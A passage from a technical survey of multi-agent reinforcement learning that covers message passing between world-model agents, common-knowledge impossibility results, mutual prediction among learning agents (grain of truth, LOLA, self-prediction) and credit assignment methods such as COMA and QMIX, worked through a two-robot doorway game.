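| Dreamer-CPC, four symbols with 5 values each | 39.9 (34.2–40.8) | 28.5 (23.9–31.6) |
| Dreamer-CPC, one symbol with 20 values | 19.7 (8.5–25.4) | 20.5 (19.0–22.5) |
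| IPPO-CPC, messages from the current observation only (better format) | 7.3 | 5.5 |
| World models without messages | 0.5 | 5.9 |
| Independent PPO without messages | 1.7 | 4.7 |

With the four-symbol format, the agents reached about three quarters of the score that shared observations allow. A single symbol with 20 values could name any of Observer's 16 cells, so the low one-symbol score in Observer reflects the difficulty of learning a code rather than a lack of capacity. The lead over IPPO-CPC could have more than one cause, because IPPO-CPC also lacks a world model. Memory in the messages can't explain the lead in Observer, where the current observation already contains everything worth sending. CatchApple tests memory better, because one observation doesn't show which way an object is drifting.

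Information flows only one way in these tasks, because one agent never acts. The results show that an agent can learn to use a partner's knowledge, but not that two agents can coordinate their choices. The researchers also did not analyse what the messages mean. *Embodied Multi-Agent Coordination by Aligning World Models Through Dialogue* (2026) similarly asks whether conversations between language-model agents align their world models or only appear to.

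### Sending a plan

An agent can also tell others what it intends to do. *Communicating Plans, Not Percepts* (Hill, Koh and Jishnuanandh, 2025) compares this with a communication code learned entirely from reward. Two agents had to occupy two different goals on a grid, and each could see only two cells in any direction. They gained 1 point for success, lost 0.1 if both stood on the same goal, and lost 0.01 per step.

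In the learned-code version, each agent's policy produced an action and a one-bit message. In the plan version, the agent encoded its observation and its partner's last message as an internal state $z_t$ and then imagined three steps:

$$\tilde a_{t+k} \sim \pi(\cdot \mid z_{t+k}), \qquad z_{t+k+1} = \text{ReLU}\big(W[z_{t+k}, \text{embed}(\tilde a_{t+k})] + b\big), \qquad k = 0, 1, 2$$

The ReLU function sets negative numbers to zero. The same policy $\pi$ chose both the real and the imagined actions. A small attention network then compressed the three imagined states into eight symbols with eight possible values each, and the partner received the symbols at the next step.

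| Grid | No messages | Learned one-bit messages | Plan messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 | 0.0% | 30.8% | 99.9% |
| 15 × 15 | 0.0% | 12.2% | 96.5% |

The success rate with learned messages fell by more than half on the larger grid, while plan messages remained reliable. The learned messages had helped little even on a 6-by-6 grid with limited vision, where replacing every message with the same constant lowered the success rate only from 31.9% to 30.3%.

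However, the comparison doesn't show that plans made the difference, because a plan message carried 24 bits and a learned message carried one. Hill and colleagues tried larger learned messages, but training failed almost completely, which suggests that the reward signal was too weak to establish a richer code. They also don't describe a loss that compares the imagined states with what really happens, so the "plan" might just be a deeper network for composing messages. They don't report repeated runs or error bars.

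The scores of zero are also a sign of failed training, because the task can be solved without messages. On the smaller grid, both agents could follow a fixed loop through all 100 cells, and each could stop at the first goal its partner wasn't occupying. Both would reach their goals within the 200 steps allowed.

Better evidence for sharing plans comes from *Empowering Multi-Robot Cooperation via Sequential World Models* (2025), in which robots pass predicted trajectories to one another in sequence. The full system did better than a version whose robots had world models but didn't share plans. That version clearly beat one without world models, whose robots exchanged only single-step messages. Passing plans in sequence also helps at the doorway, because B can plan around A's choice if A announces first. If both announce "go" at the same moment, both may give way, announce "wait", and then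 both go again.

### Why confirmations never produce certainty

Messages get lost, so it may seem sensible for agents to confirm everything they receive. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, prove that confirmations can't remove all doubt. Let $E\varphi$ mean that everyone in a group knows the fact $\varphi$. Common knowledge, $C\varphi$, means that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end:

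$$E^{k+1}\varphi = E(E^k\varphi), \qquad C\varphi = E\varphi \wedge E^2\varphi \wedge E^3\varphi \wedge \dots$$

Their main example is the coordinated attack problem. Two generals on separate hills will win if they attack together, but either will lose if it attacks alone. They can communicate only by messenger, and the enemy may capture any messenger. Neither general will attack without being certain that the other will too, and neither will attack if no message arrives. On the night in question, every messenger gets through:

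1. The first general proposes an attack at dawn. The second now knows the plan, but the first doesn't know that the message arrived.
2. The second general sends a confirmation. The first now knows that the second knows, but the second doesn't know that the confirmation arrived.
3. The first general confirms the confirmation, which leaves the first general in doubt again. Each delivery adds at most one level $E^k$, and common knowledge needs all of them.

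No cleverer scheme works either. Suppose some scheme guarantees a joint attack, and let $n$ be the smallest number of delivered messages with which any scheme can do so. Then $n$ cannot be zero, because the generals don't attack without communication. The sender of the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived, so he would attack even if it were lost. Since the generals always attack together, the receiver would then attack without it too. So $n-1$ delivered messages would have been enough, which contradicts the choice of $n$.

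Halpern and Moses also prove that a guaranteed joint attack requires common knowledge of the attack. If messages can fail, a group can have common knowledge of a fact only if the group would have had that knowledge without receiving any messages. Even guaranteed delivery may not be enough if its timing is uncertain, because a fact must become common knowledge for all members at the same instant.

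### The electronic mail game

*The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) gives an example in which a hundred levels of knowledge are much worse than infinitely many. In a version with simplified payoffs, a load is ready to lift with probability 0.49, the figure used in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof*, and only robot A can see whether it is ready. If both robots lift a ready load, each gains 10 points. A robot that lifts alone, or lifts a load that isn't ready, loses 20. A robot that holds back gets 0 whatever the other does.

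When the load is ready, A's computer sends a message. The two computers then automatically confirm every message they receive. The channel loses 1% of messages, and the exchange stops when one is lost. Each robot knows only how many messages its own computer has sent.

If the load isn't ready, A holds back. If B hears nothing, the load is almost certainly not ready, so B holds back too. Suppose A has sent one message and received no confirmation. The channel lost either A's message, with probability 0.01, or B's confirmation, with probability $0.99 \times 0.01 = 0.0099$. The chance that A's message was lost is therefore slightly above one half, and if it was lost, B is holding back. Lifting would be worth at most about $0.497 \times 10 - 0.503 \times 20 = -5.1$ points to A, so A holds back. If B has sent one confirmation and heard nothing more, B faces the same odds about its own last message,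 so it holds back too. The same argument applies to any number of messages, so neither robot lifts even after a hundred confirmations. If the load's readiness were common knowledge, each robot would do best to lift provided the other did too. According to *Faulty Communication*, the result also holds under more realistic timing and can extend to more than two players.

### Coordinating with high probability

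These results still allow coordination that works nearly every time. In the lifting game, suppose the computers send one message and no confirmations. A lifts whenever the load is ready, and B lifts whenever the message arrives. A can expect $0.99 \times 10 - 0.01 \times 20 = 9.7$ points from lifting a ready load, so it has no reason to deviate, and neither does B. The endless confirmations prevented coordination because they always left one robot unsure whether its last message had arrived.

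Teams with a shared reward can coordinate even with the confirmations. In Rubinstein's game, a player who holds back loses nothing when the other acts alone. If instead both robots lose 20 points when one lifts alone, A does better to lift after one unconfirmed message, because holding back would risk leaving B to lift alone. Lifting then averages −5.1 points and holding back about −10. Most of the systems in this field train teams with a shared reward, so the failure to coordinate in Rubinstein's game mainly matters for robots with different owners.

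The choice of message matters too. At the doorway, the robots could agree that A always waits and B goes only after receiving "you go" from A. If the channel loses 10% of messages, the team earns $0.9 \times 10 - 0.1 \times 1 = 8.9$ on average, because a lost message makes both robots wait rather than crash. Sending three copies raises this to almost 10 if losses are independent, but a jammed radio would lose all three.

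Halpern and Moses describe weaker forms of common knowledge that many real systems can attain, in which agents act within a bounded time of one another or just eventually. These weaker forms are enough at the doorway, where B only has to wait until A has passed. Agents can also start with shared knowledge, as licensed drivers do with the rule for red lights. A team that trains together can learn a convention that serves the same purpose without messages, though a partner trained elsewhere may not share it.

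### Messages inside imagined rollouts

If A's policy depends on B's messages, A also needs those messages when it trains on imagined rollouts. The real B isn't there to send them, so they must be generated, which adds computation and error. With eight agents all writing to one another, one imagined step involves 56 message deliveries, and a 15-step rollout involves 840. If each step had an independent 95% chance of having all its messages correct, only about 46% of rollouts would have correct messages at all 15 steps.

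Dreamer-CPC deals with this by letting the agents imagine together. At every imagined step, each agent's own network composes a message and sends it to the others, so no agent has to guess how its partner would phrase things. But the agents need a reliable link throughout training. Each agent also still samples its own imagined state, so the states can drift apart, as Deihim and colleagues expected in MATWM. For example, A could report that an object is falling when it has already landed in B's rollout. Exchanging messages should reduce this drift but can't rule it out.

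Agents can also train with messages and act without them. In *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination*, Shmueli and Shperberg (2026) extended MAMBA to do this and found that acting without messages can lower reward in continuous control. As in MAMBA, the messages contain teammates' previous actions and internal states. An agent can therefore take account of what the others did and inferred, but not of what they are about to do, which is what A most needs to know at the door. They also derive a bound on the error in imagined costs that splits according to which agents communicate.

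Using fewer links reduces communication. *IntNet* (2026), a system for cooperative driving, uses a scheduler to decide which vehicles exchange observations and predicted intentions at each step. Sending plans could reduce the number of messages further, since one message can cover several steps and the sender needs to send another only when its plan changes. Between messages, the receiver has to rely on the last plan, which is risky if the sender is still learning and its policy has changed since it sent that plan.

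## Can a prediction of a learning agent stay accurate?

All four views have difficulty when B keeps learning. B may change its habits after A has learned them, or drop a plan after announcing it. One interpretation is that this non-stationarity is only a nuisance, and A needs more or fresher data. Another is that it limits how well two learning agents can predict each other, because each agent acts on its predictions and so changes the behaviour that the other is trying to predict.

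### The doorway when both robots learn

As before, A should wait once B's probability of going, $q$, exceeds $11/31$. If A relies on a model fitted at $q = 0.2$, it will still go after B has moved to $q = 0.8$, and will average −6 instead of the 7.8 it would get by waiting. Fresh data would solve the problem if A were the only agent reacting to it.

Now let both robots react. Each expects the other to repeat its last action and chooses the best response. If they start with a collision, the meetings go like this:

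| Meeting | A | B | Team reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | go | go | −10 |
| 2 | wait | wait | −1 |
| 3 | go | go | −10 |
| 4 | wait | wait | −1 |

The cycle never ends, and the team averages −5.5. Every prediction is wrong because the other robot has made the same adjustment. If one robot had gone and the other had waited at the first meeting, the same rule would have kept them repeating those choices forever.

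A longer memory doesn't help. Suppose each robot keeps a complete record and expects the other to go as often as it has so far, a rule called fictitious play. After a first collision, both wait twice, both go, both wait twice, both go, and so on. The share of meetings in which each robot goes approaches $11/31$, and both robots estimate that share more and more accurately. But they always choose the same action, so the team averages about −4.2 while each robot's model predicts 2.9.

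A could instead predict B's reaction. If B responds to A's last action, B will wait after A has gone, so A can keep going and the team earns 10 every time. But if B reasons in the same way, each expects the other to wait after a collision, and they collide again at every meeting. Nested beliefs led to the same failure when both robots reasoned at the same level.

Gradual learning can end better. If A goes with probability $p$ and B with probability $q$, the team's average reward is

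$$V(p, q) = -31pq + 11p + 11q - 1$$

Suppose each robot repeatedly changes its own probability by $\eta$ times the slope of $V$, where $\eta$ is a small step size. The slope is $11 - 31q$ for A and $11 - 31p$ for B, so the difference $p - q$ grows by a factor of $1 + 31\eta$ per step. With $\eta = 0.01$, two robots that start near 35% and differ by one percentage point reach a convention within about 20 steps. After that, neither policy changes and predictions stay accurate. But if $p$ and $q$ start equal, they stay equal, and the team never averages more than 2.9.

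### How quickly a prediction goes out of date

While B is still learning, A's model stays useful for only a limited time. A model that sets $q$ at 0.2 leads A to the right choice until $q$ reaches 0.355. Reaching 0.355 takes at least 15 meetings if $q$ rises by at most 0.01 per meeting, and at least 154 if it rises by at most 0.001.

Malenfant (2026), in *Reinforcing the World's Edge*, proves a more general version. Malenfant looks at patterns that appear in most of an agent's successful episodes, such as finding a key before reaching a door. Such a pattern remains common enough to rely on for at least

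$$\frac{m\, p_0}{c\eta\,(H-1)}$$

episodes. The margin $m$ is the amount by which the pattern's share of successful episodes exceeds the required share, and $p_0$ is the initial proportion of episodes that succeed. The partner's policy changes by at most $c\eta$ per update, where $\eta$ is its learning rate, and an episode has at most $H-1$ steps. With $m = 0.2$, $p_0 = 0.5$, ten steps and $c\eta = 0.001$, the pattern lasts at least ten episodes. Halving the learning rate doubles this guaranteed lifetime. In a corridor task simple enough to solve exactly, the measured lifetimes followed the same inverse relation almost perfectly.

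A therefore has to collect data faster than B makes it obsolete. Suppose A estimates $q$ from the last $n$ meetings while $q$ drifts by $\delta$ per meeting. For $q$ near one half, the typical error is roughly

$$\frac{1}{2\sqrt{n}} + \frac{\delta n}{2}$$

The first part is sampling noise, which shrinks as A uses more meetings. The second is the delay from averaging over older versions of B, which grows with the number of meetings. With $\delta = 0.001$, the error is smallest, about 0.09, when A uses about 63 meetings. If B learned ten times faster, the smallest error would be about 0.20. MATWM makes the same compromise between noise and delay by favoring recent experience.

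This limit applies to models that assume B will behave as it recently has. If A knew that $q$ rises by one percentage point per meeting, it could use all its data to estimate the trend. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) calls this prospective learning, because the agent improves its policy for a predicted future instead of the past.

### When rational learners come to predict each other

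Game theorists had already studied prospective learning in its most general form. They treat B's entire way of learning as one strategy, a rule that gives the probability of each action after every possible history. Both "go 20% of the time" and "respond to A's last action" are strategies. The second rule stays fixed even as B's behaviour changes from one meeting to the next.

Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, considered players in an infinitely repeated game who update their beliefs about each other's strategies by Bayes' rule. They proved that if these beliefs are compatible with the strategies the players actually use, the players eventually predict future play accurately.

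The central condition is easiest to see when A has a list of possible strategies for B. A gives each strategy $\nu$ a prior weight $w(\nu)$ and predicts with the mixture $\xi = \sum_\nu w(\nu)\,\nu$. If B's true strategy $\mu$ is on the list with a positive weight, A's beliefs contain a grain of truth. For every history $x$, it follows that

$$\xi(x) \ge w(\mu)\,\mu(x)$$

Taking logarithms and averaging over the histories that can really occur gives a limit on the total prediction error:

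$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbb{E}\big[\text{KL}(\mu_t \,\|\, \xi_t)\big] \le \ln \frac{1}{w(\mu)}$$

Here $\mu_t$ and $\xi_t$ are the true and predicted probabilities of B's action at meeting $t$. If A gives the true strategy a weight of only one in a thousand, the errors over infinitely many meetings add up to at most 6.9, so they must shrink towards zero. This holds even if B keeps changing its behaviour, so on this account non-stationarity alone doesn't prevent accurate prediction.

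Kalai and Lehrer also showed that play comes close to a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own. A single meeting at the doorway has three equilibria: "A goes first", "B goes first", and each robot going with probability $11/31$. The third yields only 2.9, so accurate prediction doesn't guarantee good coordination.

### Why the grain of truth is hard to secure

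A's list must include the strategy that B follows, but B also chooses its strategy based on its beliefs about A. Suppose each robot thinks the other either always goes with probability 0.2 or always goes with probability 0.7, and initially finds the two equally likely. Each estimates a 0.45 chance that the other will go, so both wait. Seeing the other wait lowers the estimate to 0.34, so both go. The collision raises it to 0.48, and both wait again. Both robots apply Bayes' rule correctly at every step, but their choices match forever. Neither robot's list includes the kind of strategy both are using, in which a robot updates its beliefs and acts on them.

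Adding that strategy to the lists doesn't solve the problem. As Meulemans and colleagues explain, once B's list grows, B's predictions and best strategy change. The new strategy may not be on A's list. If A adds it, A's best strategy changes too, and may no longer be on B's list. The players need lists that already contain the best responses to beliefs over those same lists.

Small lists of this kind exist. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes Kalai and Lehrer's example for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each strategy on the list cooperates until a set round, or until someone defects before then, and defects forever after that. A player who expects the other to defect first in round 50 does best to defect in round 49, and "cooperate until round 49" is also on the list. But a robot with only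 this list can't learn to predict a partner who cooperates again after a defection.

Larger lists run into impossibility results. Wyeth and colleagues summarise the work of John Nachbar, who proved in 1997 and 2005 that no set of strategies can meet four conditions at once in a broad class of repeated games:

- Each player learns to predict the others.
- The set stays the same under simple changes, such as swapping the names of two actions.
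- For every randomised strategy in the set, there is also a deterministic one that takes only actions to which the randomised strategy gives a real chance.
- Each player always has a nearly best response within the set.

The doorway belongs to this class of games. Suppose robots A and B follow the same deterministic strategy. They see matching histories, so they always make the same choice. But if A had learned to predict B, it would do the opposite of B. Randomising would let the robots avoid this contradiction, but they would still sometimes collide.

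In *On the impossibility of predicting the behavior of rational agents*, Foster and Young (2001) show that prediction can also fail when players are uncertain about each other's payoffs. In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. One wins if the sides match, and the other wins if they differ. A predictable player loses, so both should randomise. But a rational player randomises only if both actions have exactly the same expected value. If each payoff also includes a small random amount that the opponent doesn't know, an exact tie has probability zero, so each player has one best action. An opponent who could predict that action would exploit it, the player would then change its behaviour, and the prediction would fail. Foster and Young conclude that in some games no learning rule lets rational players predict each other, even approximately.

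Unlike players in matching pennies, who each benefit from being unpredictable, robots with a shared reward at the doorway benefit from being predictable. They can follow a convention such as "A goes first" without randomising, and small changes in the payoffs wouldn't change that convention. Foster and Young's argument is therefore a serious concern for rival robots, but it doesn't show that a team must fail.

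### A consistent answer to circular questions

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) constructs a large set of strategies that includes an agent's best strategy when it expects the other agents to use strategies from the same set. The construction uses a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers whether the probability that a program gives a certain output is above a chosen threshold, even if the program consults the same oracle. If the probability equals the threshold, the oracle may answer at random.

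Suppose A's program queries the oracle on whether B will go with a probability above $11/31$, then waits if the answer is yes and goes if it is no. B runs the same program with a query about A. If the true probability were higher than $11/31$, the oracle must answer yes, and B would never go. If it were lower, the oracle must answer no, and B would always go. Only a probability of exactly $11/31$ is consistent, so the oracle answers no in $11/31$ of cases. Both predictions are then correct, although the team still averages only 2.9.

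The set contains every strategy that an ordinary computer could follow, as well as the best responses of Bayesian agents whose beliefs cover the set. Each such agent has a grain of truth even when the others are equally capable. Wyeth and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the 2016 paper, note that it did not fully prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, and they supply the proof. Nachbar's result does not apply to the set because some of its randomised strategies have no deterministic counterpart, and Foster and Young's does not apply because the oracle can make the values of two actions exactly equal.

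Wyeth and colleagues also cover agents that don't know what game they are playing. Bayesian agents in this position may never learn enough, because they can wrongly believe that exploring is too dangerous. The proof instead uses Thompson sampling, in which an agent draws one hypothesis at random from its current beliefs, acts for a while as if it were true, and then draws again. With this method, the probability that each agent's policy is nearly a best response approaches 1.

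This shows that consistent mutual prediction is logically possible, but it isn't a practical method. A computer can approximate a suitable oracle more and more closely, but it can never determine how close the approximation is. The agents must also share the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find that assumption hard to justify, though they speculate that it might be reasonable for members of a common culture. For robots from rival manufacturers, sharing an oracle would amount to agreeing in advance on how to resolve every circular question.

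### Accounting for the partner's next learning step

In 2018, Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced a much simpler approach called Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA). While an ordinary learner treats its partner's policy as fixed during each update, a LOLA agent predicts its partner's next update and accounts for how its own policy affects it.

Let $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ be the parameters of the two policies, and let $V^A$ and $V^B$ be the agents' expected rewards. An ordinary learner changes $\theta_A$ in the direction $\nabla_A V^A$, which increases its reward fastest. A LOLA agent assumes that B will take an ordinary learning step,

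$$\Delta\theta_B = \eta\, \nabla_B V^B(\theta_A, \theta_B)$$

and tries to maximise its reward after that step:

$$V^A(\theta_A, \theta_B + \Delta\theta_B) \approx V^A(\theta_A, \theta_B) + (\nabla_B V^A)^\top \Delta\theta_B$$

Because $\Delta\theta_B$ depends on $\theta_A$, differentiating the right-hand side with respect to $\theta_A$ gives

$$\nabla_A V^A + (\nabla_A \nabla_B V^A)\, \Delta\theta_B + \eta\, (\nabla_A \nabla_B V^B)\, \nabla_B V^A$$

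The middle term accounts for B's new position. The last term captures A's influence on B's learning. It multiplies the effect of A's parameters on B's learning step by the effect of B's parameters on A's reward.

At the doorway, suppose $p = 0.5$, $q = 0.3$ and $\eta = 0.01$. An ordinary learner finds a slope of $11 - 31q = 1.7$ towards going more often. A LOLA agent predicts that $q$ will fall by 0.045, which adds about 1.4 to the slope. It also accounts for the fact that going more often would push B further towards waiting, which adds another 1.4. The total is about 4.5, so A commits to going much sooner than an ordinary learner would.

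The prediction is wrong if B uses LOLA too. B would then lower $q$ by about 0.056, because B is also trying to influence A. Meulemans and colleagues identify this as a general flaw in LOLA and many of its successors, because each agent often assumes that the others don't anticipate learning. If A models B as a LOLA agent, the same error recurs one level up. LOLA can also disturb an equilibrium when the agents' interests differ. The first two terms are zero when neither agent's own slope gives it a reason to change, but the last term can still push A away from the equilibrium if a change in B's policy would benefit A.

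Later work corrects this by having agents learn how their partners change instead of assuming a rule for them. The in-context agents of Weis and colleagues receive no description of their partner's learning method, so they learn how the partner changes within a game. Meulemans and colleagues develop the idea in theory and include the agent itself in the prediction.

### Agents that predict themselves

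An ordinary world model predicts what will follow from an action, but not which action the agent will take. Meulemans and colleagues propose a model that predicts both. Its hypotheses are complete "universes", each of which contains the agent, its surroundings and the other agents. The agent updates its belief in each universe $\lambda$ after its own actions as well as after its observations:

$$w(\lambda \mid h, a) = w(\lambda \mid h)\, \frac{\lambda(a \mid h)}{\rho(a \mid h)}$$

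Here $h$ is the history, $a$ is the agent's own action and $\rho$ is the mixture of all the universes. The agent's action can therefore be evidence about what a similar agent will do.

Suppose A thinks there is a 50% chance that B is an exact copy that will make the same choice, and a 50% chance that B is unrelated and goes 20% of the time. A also initially gives itself a 50% chance of going. If A ignores the possible link between its choice and B's, it puts B's chance of going at 35%. Going is then worth 3 and waiting 2.85, so A goes. If A accounts for the link, B's chance of going is 60% if A goes and 10% if A waits. Going is then worth −2 and waiting 0.1, so A waits. If B really is a copy, this avoids a collision but leaves both robots waiting, because two identical robots can't work out which should go first through self-prediction alone.

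The gain is greater in a prisoner's dilemma against a copy. Standard game theory recommends defecting because one player's choice doesn't cause the other's. An agent that treats its choice as evidence expects its copy to do the same, so it cooperates and gets 1 point instead of 0. Philosophers dispute whether this is rational. Causal decision theory evaluates an action only by its effects, whereas evidential decision theory also counts what the action reveals. Meulemans and colleagues choose the evidential theory partly because it allows more cooperation, and partly because today's large prediction models estimate conditional probabilities of this kind.

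A self-predicting model can also learn over time that its agent's policy keeps improving, and include those improvements in its forecasts. It can forecast its partners' improvements in the same way, without assuming a particular learning rule. If the agent's prior beliefs contain a grain of truth, meaning they give nonzero probability to the true universe, including the agent itself, then the agent's predictions converge to the true probabilities.

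Meulemans and colleagues prove that agents with such beliefs can exist, but their construction relies on reflective oracles or a similar idealised predictor. Their equilibrium result also allows each agent to act on its own, possibly mistaken, beliefs about how similar the others are. For example, an agent that mistakes a defector for a copy of itself will cooperate and lose a point.

### An experiment with partners that keep learning

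The convergence theorems show that changing behaviour is predictable in principle, while the doorway cycles show that ordinary learning rules can fail to predict it even with unlimited data. The StarCraft results don't tell us which outcome to expect from trained world models, because they score teams whose policies stay fixed during the test battles. If B continued to learn after deployment, the four views would lead to different expectations:

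| View | What stays fixed while B learns | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Train on joint information | The physical result of each pair of actions | A's fixed policy fits B less and less well until the team trains together again |
| Learn others as surroundings | B's way of changing, if A has met similar learners | Errors grow with B's learning speed unless A has learned to predict the changes |
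| Infer goals and beliefs | B's goal | A copes with new habits, but makes errors while B still pursues its goal clumsily |
| Exchange messages and plans | The meaning of the messages | A stays accurate at any learning speed if B truthfully announces each action |

A suitable experiment would pair each kind of agent with several versions of B that learn at different speeds. Immediately after each of B's updates, the researchers could read B's true action probabilities from its network and compare them with A's predictions. A model that had learned how B learns would be accurate at those moments, unlike one that merely tracks B.

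The experiment also needs a control that separates the effect of B changing from the effect of B reacting to A. In the live condition, B would learn from its meetings with A. In the recorded condition, B would replay, in order, the policies saved from an earlier run with a different partner, so it would change just as much but not in response to the current A. If more data reduced A's errors to near zero in both conditions, non-stationarity would be a problem that A could overcome with enough data. If the errors disappeared in the recorded condition but persisted in the live one however much data A had, feedback between the two learners would be the cause.

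Malenfant's result provides a numerical benchmark. If A's model only tracks B, doubling B's learning rate should roughly halve the time before A's predictions fail. A model that anticipates B's learning should stay accurate for longer. The closest evidence is Malenfant's reanalysis of eight pairs of learning agents in a food-collecting game, which Malenfant describes as exploratory. It suggests that the loss of shared patterns is associated with failure.

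Researchers should run the experiment with both shared and opposed rewards. Foster and Young's argument gives reason to expect persistent errors when the agents' interests conflict. If the errors were just as persistent in teams with a shared reward, the learning methods would be the more likely cause, since teammates gain nothing from being unpredictable.

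## Which agent caused the shared result?

Teammates that predict one another accurately still face the problem of credit assignment, which has two parts. Temporal credit assignment means working out when the action that caused a result happened. If A and B collide at the door, for example, the mistake may have been A's decision to speed up three seconds earlier. But B could have braked, so the team also has to work out which agent caused the collision, which is called structural credit assignment.

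Ordinary single-agent algorithms already deal with the temporal part. In Q-learning, an agent keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the total future reward after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and corrects it after each step:

$$Q(s_t, a_t) \leftarrow Q(s_t, a_t) + \alpha\big[r_t + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s_{t+1}, a') - Q(s_t, a_t)\big]$$

Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 at the end gradually raises the estimates for earlier steps, to 9 one step before and 8.1 two steps before. But everyone in a team receives the same $r_t$, so this rule gives equal credit to the robot that cleared the passage and the robot that did nothing.

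### Comparing with an action not taken

Difference rewards, an idea from the early 2000s, compare the team's reward with what it would have been if one agent had acted differently:

$$D_i = R(s, a) - R(s, (a_{-i}, c_i))$$

Here $a$ is the joint action, $a_{-i}$ is the other agents' actions, and $c_i$ is a default action that replaces agent $i$'s own. The subtracted term doesn't depend on what agent $i$ did, so any action that raises $D_i$ also raises the team's reward. *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (Foerster et al., 2017) points out that the method usually needs a simulator to compute the subtracted term, and that it is often unclear which default action to choose.

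Their own method, COMA, avoids both problems. It trains a central critic that estimates the value $Q(s,a)$ of each joint action, and then subtracts the average value over everything agent $i$ might have done under its current policy:

$$A_i(s, a) = Q(s, a) - \sum_{a'_i} \pi_i(a'_i \mid h_i)\, Q(s, (a_{-i}, a'_i))$$

The sum is called a counterfactual baseline. The critic takes the other agents' actions as input and outputs one value for each action of agent $i$. It therefore needs only ten outputs for an agent with ten actions, however large the team is.

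Suppose A goes, B waits and the team earns 10. If the default action is "wait", A's difference reward is 10 − (−1) = 11, because the team would earn −1 if both robots waited. B's is 0 because B was already waiting. For COMA, suppose each robot goes half of the time. With B waiting, A's two actions earn 10 and −1, an average of 4.5, so A gets 10 − 4.5 = 5.5. With A going, B's two actions earn −10 and 10, an average of 0, so B gets 10 − 0 = 10.

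The two rules rank the robots in opposite orders because they compare each robot's action with different alternatives. The difference reward compares B's waiting with the default action, which is also waiting, while COMA compares it with a policy that would have caused a collision half of the time. If the default were "go", the difference reward would give A 0 and B 20.

COMA's ranking also changes as the robots learn. If A goes with probability $p$ and B with probability $q$, their credits for this meeting are $11(1-p)$ and $20q$. Both credits shrink to zero as the robots settle on "A goes first", even though this convention earns the team its 10 points.

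Giving each agent one number cannot remove this ambiguity. *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (Ben-Gal and Tong, 2026) proves that once agents interact, no fixed individual contributions can add up to the right value for every group of agents. At the doorway, for example, changing A's action from "wait" to "go" adds 11 points if B waits but subtracts 20 if B goes.

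For training, the disagreement matters less than it seems. The table shows A's credit for every possible meeting, again with both robots going half of the time:

| A | B | Shared reward | Difference reward, default "wait" | COMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| goes | goes | −10 | −20 | −10 |
| goes | waits | +10 | +11 | +5.5 |
| waits | goes | +10 | 0 | +10 |
| waits | waits | −1 | 0 | −5.5 |

In all three columns, going earns A 11 more than waiting when B waits and 20 less when B goes. The three signals therefore change A's policy in the same direction on average and differ only in how noisy they are. For such a robot, a standard policy-gradient update towards going is half its credit, with the sign reversed if it waited. The average update is about −1.1 for all three signals, but the variance is 17.5 for the shared reward, 15.0 for COMA and 31.3 for the difference reward. With this default action,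 the difference reward is worse for learning than the shared reward, which involves no credit assignment.

Ben-Gal and Tong prove that, in general, subtracting a baseline that does not depend on the agent's own action leaves the average update unchanged, so subtracting it can help only by reducing noise.

### Dividing the team's value among its members

Another approach is to learn a separate value for each agent. Sunehag, Lever and colleagues did this in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (2017) to prevent what they called the lazy agent problem. When they trained two agents as a single centralised learner, one agent sometimes learned a useful policy first. When the other agent explored, it hindered the first and lowered the team's reward, so it learned to do nothing.

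Their method, VDN, assumes that the team's value is a sum:

$$Q_{\text{tot}}(h, a) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} Q_i(h_i, a_i)$$

The learning algorithm compares the sum with the team's reward and passes the error back to each $Q_i$, so nobody has to define individual rewards. After training, each agent chooses the action with the highest $Q_i$ given its own history, and these choices together maximise the sum.

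QMIX, first published in 2018, keeps this last property but allows more complicated combinations. As Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2020), in *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, explain, individual choices still maximise the team's value if raising any agent's value never lowers the total:

$$Q_{\text{tot}} = f_s(Q_1, \dots, Q_n), \qquad \frac{\partial Q_{\text{tot}}}{\partial Q_i} \ge 0 \ \text{ for every } i$$

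A mixing network computes $f_s$. Its weights cannot be negative, but they can depend on the full state $s$, which is available during training. After training, agents can act without the mixing network.

Rashid and colleagues show QMIX's advantage over VDN in a small game. One agent first chooses between two rounds. The first always gives a reward of 7. The second gives 8 if both agents pick action B, 1 if only one does and 0 if neither does. After training on random play, VDN's summed estimate for the best result of the second round was only 6.5, so its agents chose the first and received 7. QMIX learned the correct value, and its agents received 8.

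The doorway payoffs don't satisfy QMIX's condition. When B waits, the team earns 10 if A goes and −1 if A waits, so $Q_A(\text{go})$ must be higher than $Q_A(\text{wait})$. When B goes, the team earns −10 if A goes and 10 if A waits, so $Q_A(\text{go})$ must be lower, which contradicts the first requirement. Rashid and colleagues note that the same problem arises whenever an agent's best action depends on what another agent does at the same moment.

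If all four pairs of actions are equally common in the training data, the monotonic function with the smallest squared error gives −10 for a collision and about 6.3 for each of the other three pairs. It ranks waiting above going for each robot, so both wait and the team earns −1. VDN's best fit also makes both robots wait, since its highest prediction is 6.75 for that pair. An inexact fit can still lead to the right decision. If A already goes in 90% of meetings and B in 10%, QMIX's closest fit gives the highest value to "A goes, B waits".

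Difference rewards, COMA, VDN and QMIX date from before 2025, but more recent systems reuse parts of them. MARIE and MA-JEPA train their policies with central critics, and the MA-JEPA paper still uses QMIX as a baseline. Training for language-model agents has also revived comparisons with an action the agent did not take.

### Simulating the alternative

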